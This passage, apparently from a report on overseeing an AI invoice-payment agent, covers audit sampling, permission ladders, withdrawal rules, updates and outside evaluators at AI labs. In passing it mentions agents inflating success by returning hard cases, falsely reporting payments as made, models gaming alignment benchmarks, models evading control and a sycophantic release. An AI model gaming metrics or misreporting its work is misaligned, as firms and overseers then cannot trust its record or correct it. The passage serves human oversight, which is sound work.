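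Next, the firm logs every attempt, including invoices the agent hands back. This lets the firm see when an agent has raised its success rate only by handing back more of the hard invoices. The best support for logging every attempt comes from eBay, where ranking sellers by positive ratings per sale, rather than per rating, made buyers more likely to return. That evidence is only an analogy, since it concerns sellers rather than software.

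The manager's opinion of the agent belongs in a separate, private field. Employers on the freelance marketplace were more candid in private than in public, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows the risk of confusing approval with quality. The opinion is still useful because it can reveal problems that don't show up in a count of correct payments, such as notes that take too long to read.

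### Who checks, and which payments

Someone who didn't choose the agent should check its work, since a manager who recommended it has a reason to overlook its mistakes. The support for this is mostly an analogy with auditing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) applies a similar principle to the outsiders who assess its models, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

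The accountant checks everything while the agent is on trial, but a random sample is enough afterwards. Checking 50 of 500 monthly invoices costs $200 instead of $2,000, and if the agent starts getting 5% of payments wrong, there is only a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that all 50 look fine. The sample has to be random so that neither people nor software can predict it. If the accountant checked only payments above $1,000, a fraudster who knew this could avoid the check by sending three bills for $900.

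The firm can still check large payments more often, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it checks 20 of 400 small payments and finds two errors, then checks 50 of 100 large payments and finds one error. The raw error rate is 3 in 70, or 4.3%. But each small payment it checked represents 20 and each large one represents two, so the best estimate is 42 errors in all 500 payments, or 8.4%.

Some outcomes arrive late, and people will argue about others. The record might therefore include a payment only after 60 days, when most suppliers' statements have arrived, and a disputed payment might count as a failure until the accountant has settled it. If six of 600 payments are in dispute and the rest are fine, the observed error rate is between zero and 1%. If the agent's next permission depends on where the rate falls in that range, the decision to grant it has to wait until the disputes are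 settled.

### When checking stops being worth it

Suppose a check costs $4 and a wrong payment costs $500. If the reviewer catches every error, a checked payment costs $4 and an unchecked one costs, on average, $500 times the failure rate. Leaving payments unchecked is cheaper when the failure rate is below 4/500, or 0.8%.

Real reviewers miss things. Let *p* be the failure rate, *c* the cost of a check, *L* the loss from a wrong payment and *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch. Leaving a payment unchecked is cheaper if

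*p* × *L* < *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, which simplifies to *p* < *c* / (*d* × *L*).

If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 1.6%. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it rises to 5.9%. Weak review raises the threshold but leaves the firm worse off. An agent that gets 1.6% of payments wrong costs the firm $8 per invoice with or without reviewers who catch half the errors, but only $4 with reviewers who catch them all. The firm should try to improve its review before deciding it can do without review.

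To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.8%, an agent needs 373 clean payments in a row. At 500 invoices a month, that takes about three weeks, plus the waiting period for late complaints. Showing that the rate is below 1.6% takes only 186 clean payments if the checks behind the record catch every error. If the same reviewers who miss half the errors also compile the record, the firm needs 373 again, because they would see a true failure rate of 1.6% as 0.8%.

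A demand for 373 clean payments is strict. An agent that fails on only 0.2% of payments, a quarter of the 0.8% threshold, has a 47% chance of passing. The firm could offer a second chance, so that an agent with one error in its first 373 payments still passes if the next 219 are clean. That raises the good agent's chance of passing to about 70%, but it also raises the chance for an agent right at the threshold from 5% to 7.6%. The firm has to set the number of chances beforehand, because a manager who keeps extending the trial until the agent passes will eventually approve almost any agent.

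A manager who used the best estimate instead of a cautious bound would stop checking much sooner, because, starting from the flat prior, the expected failure rate falls below 0.8% after 124 clean payments. The cautious bound requires another 249 checks, which cost about $1,000, a modest price for reducing the risk of mistaking a lucky agent for a good one. Once the 0.2% agent has passed, each unchecked payment costs $1 on average, compared with $4 for a check, so a firm that checks only 50 of its 500 monthly invoices saves about $1,350 a month over checking them all.

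### Losses that nobody can reverse

This calculation shouldn't decide who signs a $400,000 payment. For a loss that large, the threshold falls to one failure in 100,000, and the firm would need 50 years of payments without a failure to show that the agent meets it.

Because the rule uses averages, it also treats one big loss as acceptable if enough small savings make up for it. Dropping the checks saves this firm at most $2,000 a month, so it would need nearly 17 years of savings to pay for a single $400,000 mistake. If the mistake bankrupts the firm in the first year, the firm never collects the later savings. The $500 in the calculation comes from errors the firm has already seen, and the firm can't use a record with no disasters to estimate how large one would be.

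Proposals for delegation tend to limit an agent's authority according to the harm its mistakes could do. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database. Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, bases the agent's authority on how much damage a mistake could do, how easily people could recover from it, and what they know about the task. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, lists spending limits and rules for referring decisions back to a person among the signs that a delegation has clear bounds.

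For the invoice agent, a person would have to approve every payment above a fixed amount or to a new account, however good the agent's record is. This list should be short, because the testers who had seen 50 permission prompts were missing nearly all the dangerous ones. Someone who signs five large payments a month is more likely to read them. The firm can also make some losses reversible by having the bank hold the first payment to any new account for two days, which gives the supplier or the accountant time to object.

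### Widening and withdrawing permission

The steps for invoices from known suppliers might look like this:

| Step | What the agent may do | Record it needs first | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments for a person to approve | None | All |
| 2 | Pay up to $1,000 | 373 clean payments, or one error in 592 | A random 10% |
| 3 | Pay up to $5,000 | 1,871 clean payments of this size | A random 20% |
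| No further | A person approves anything larger | No record is enough | All |

At the third step, if a wrong payment costs $2,500 on average, the threshold falls to 0.16%. With 100 invoices a month in this range, the agent would need about 19 months to qualify, and the seller will probably have replaced the model by then. A single firm's record can therefore justify giving an agent freedom over small payments fairly quickly, but rarely over large ones.

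Products already offer rough steps towards more freedom for agents. Microsoft plans to make some of its payment agent's compulsory reviews optional, and Claude Code lets developers approve whole classes of command in advance. Neither requires the user to show a record of good results first. Mateescu warns that users can end up delegating through default settings or broad consent, without real control. A written ladder avoids this because someone has to decide on each step and can reverse it.

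The firm also needs a rule for taking permission away. Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make a delegator reconsider, including worse performance, overspending, a failed check and an agent that stops responding. They add that urgent cases need a prepared response.

Withdrawing permission after a single error would be too harsh. With 50 random checks a month, an agent that fails on 0.2% of payments has about a 70% chance of at least one recorded error within a year, so most agents this reliable would lose permission by chance.

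Under a gentler rule, the firm checks the next 100 payments after the first error, which costs $400, and withdraws permission if it finds another. The good agent has an 82% chance of getting through those 100 payments without another error, while an agent that fails on 2% of payments has a 13% chance. Some errors should end the permission immediately, such as paying an account outside the approved list or falsely reporting that a payment had gone through. In either case, the agent should keep preparing drafts so that the firm keeps learning about it.

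This part is based on arithmetic and argument. In the experiments on learning, people's reactions to errors vary a lot, which is some reason to want a fixed rule, but the experiments don't show which rule is best.

### What carries over after an update

A record belongs to one version of the agent, so when the seller changes the agent, the firm has to decide how much of the record still applies. New instructions or tools count as an update even if the model stays the same. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

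The firm can keep the same definitions, spending limits and withdrawal rule for the new version, and it can reuse the old invoices. If the accountant has already checked 1,000 of them, the firm can run the new version on those invoices without real money and compare its payments with the correct ones. This takes almost no human time, except where the payments differ. This test won't show how the agent handles a new kind of fraud, though, and it is no longer useful if the seller has trained the new version on those invoices.

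The old version's count of successes is harder to carry over to the new one. One way to do it is to estimate how often updates go wrong. Suppose the old version failed on 0.2% of payments, and the firm thinks one update in five raises the failure rate to 5%. The expected failure rate straight after an update is then 1.16% (20% × 5% + 80% × 0.2%). That is above the 0.8% threshold, so the firm should go back to checking every payment.

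After 50 payments without a failure, the chance that the update broke something drops from 20% to about 2%, and the expected failure rate is 0.3%. The agent could reasonably get its old permissions back after about 50 payments instead of 373.

That saving depends on bad updates raising the failure rate sharply. If they raised it only to 1.5%, 50 clean payments would lower the chance of a bad update from 20% to just 11%. The 20% is also invented, and a firm would have to replace it with a figure from its own updates or from other customers. Until it has one, requiring the full 373 clean payments is safer. The firm can make the wait easier by having the seller announce updates and keep the old version running until the new one has qualified.

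### Sharing records between firms

An agent may never qualify on rare tasks at a single firm. If a firm receives 25 invoices a month from new suppliers, its agent would take 15 months to handle 373 of them. Twenty similar firms using the same version of the agent could reach that number in under a month by combining their records.

Firms have good reasons not to share their logs, which show whom they buy from and at what price. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could issue anonymised statements about an agent's work without giving others access to the logs. For the invoice agent, a statement might give the version, the type of task, the number of payments and errors, and who checked them. The statement would include details that most feedback in the public registries lacks, but it would be only as reliable as the service that issued it. A firm that attracts more fraud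 than the other 19 would also need a longer record of its own.

A certificate could work in a similar way. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents bid for tasks and customers verify their skills through digital certificates. They prefer this to a central register of agents and their past results, which they doubt would scale. A certificate would have to specify the agent's version and the task it covers, and expire when either changed, to be useful to an overseer.

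Insurance would give an outsider a financial reason to count failures accurately. If each wrong payment loses $500, an agent that gets 0.2% of payments wrong causes an expected loss of $1 per payment, and one that gets 2% wrong causes $10. An insurer that knew their records might charge $1.50 per payment for the first and $12 for the second. The manager could use those prices to compare the agents' reliability without reading their logs.

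But an insurer relies on its customers not all claiming at once, and firms that use the same agent might. Suppose 1,000 insured firms each pay 500 invoices a month, with a premium of $1.50 per invoice. If a faulty update misdirects 2% of their payments, the month's claims come to $5 million, against premiums of $750,000. An insurer would probably cap what it pays for any one update. It would also want each firm to bear part of its losses, so that the firm still has a reason to check the agent's work. This argument is based on how insurance works elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues mention insurance only for accidental leaks of private data.

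Records can also protect established agents from competition, because a newcomer has none. Pallais's experiment on oDesk suggests that giving beginners a first job and a public evaluation can help them compete. This is cheaper with software, because a new agent can build up its 373 cases by preparing payments, without sending them, for invoices the accountant is checking anyway. The firm pays only for the computing. It would then start the agent on small payments, because a trial run can't show how suppliers or fraudsters will respond to the agent.

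### Outside evaluators at the AI companies

The largest current attempts at independent checking concern the companies that build the models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), which it calls embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

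The terms differ mainly in what the evaluators may see and publish. EconoTimes describes the terms for METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describe those for Apollo. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes those for Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
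|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within preset categories, and decides what falls into those | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
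| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned only from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI approves the staff it sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. He compares Goodfire's part to contract work, since the main audience for that part is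 OpenAI's own researchers.

METR had publicly reviewed Anthropic's safety claims before it received this access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research. The second version anticipated changes to the report, and METR explained how the two versions differed, so readers could compare its opinion before and after those changes.

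Redactions can make such a review hard to check. METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. Anthropic's UK head, White (2026), refused on 4 December 2026, saying the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the passages but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

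Evaluators have found partial remedies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to take METR's word for this, but METR has less reason than the companies to mislead them. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

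A firm can apply these ideas to its invoice agent. The accountant could send the full findings to the finance director as well as the manager, along with a list of any records the manager or the seller refused to hand over. It is still unknown whether such terms work, because Transluce's pilot was due to start only in December.

The firm can't simply rely on these evaluators, though, because they mostly examine whether models might deceive people or evade control, and a model that passes could still misread invoices. Their task is also harder. An accountant can find out whether a payment reached the right account, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to game them.

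Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, an approach it adapts partly from auditing in other high-stakes industries. This approach suits payments well because a seller can make claims that an auditor can test, such as that its agent makes errors on fewer than 0.8% of invoices from known suppliers.

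### When an expert distrusts a clean record

An experienced accountant may distrust an agent with a spotless record for a reason the log doesn't capture, such as two suppliers' bank details changing in the same week. Ignoring such doubts can be harmful. For example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its measurements looked good.

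The firm could let the accountant tighten the agent's permissions at any time but loosen them only as far as the record supports. Returning to full checking by mistake costs this firm at most $2,000 a month, while removing a limit by mistake could cost far more. Mateescu similarly argues that delegation is legitimate only if people keep effective ways to interrupt and refuse it.

An accountant might also object to the agent because they dislike it or fear for their job. The firm can ask for a written reason and have the objection lapse after 100 clean checks, unless the accountant has found something new. It can also count how often the extra checks find an error, which after a few years would show how often its experts' suspicions were right.

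This works only while the experts keep their skills. Mateescu warns that repeated delegation may weaken people's ability to supervise and judge the work, and Eisele thinks people must learn alongside the agent to be able to question it. Fifty random checks a month give the accountants some practice, and the firm can test whether that is enough by tracking what share of planted errors they catch. If that share falls from 80% to 40%, the firm needs twice as many clean payments to support the same bound on the agent's failure rate.
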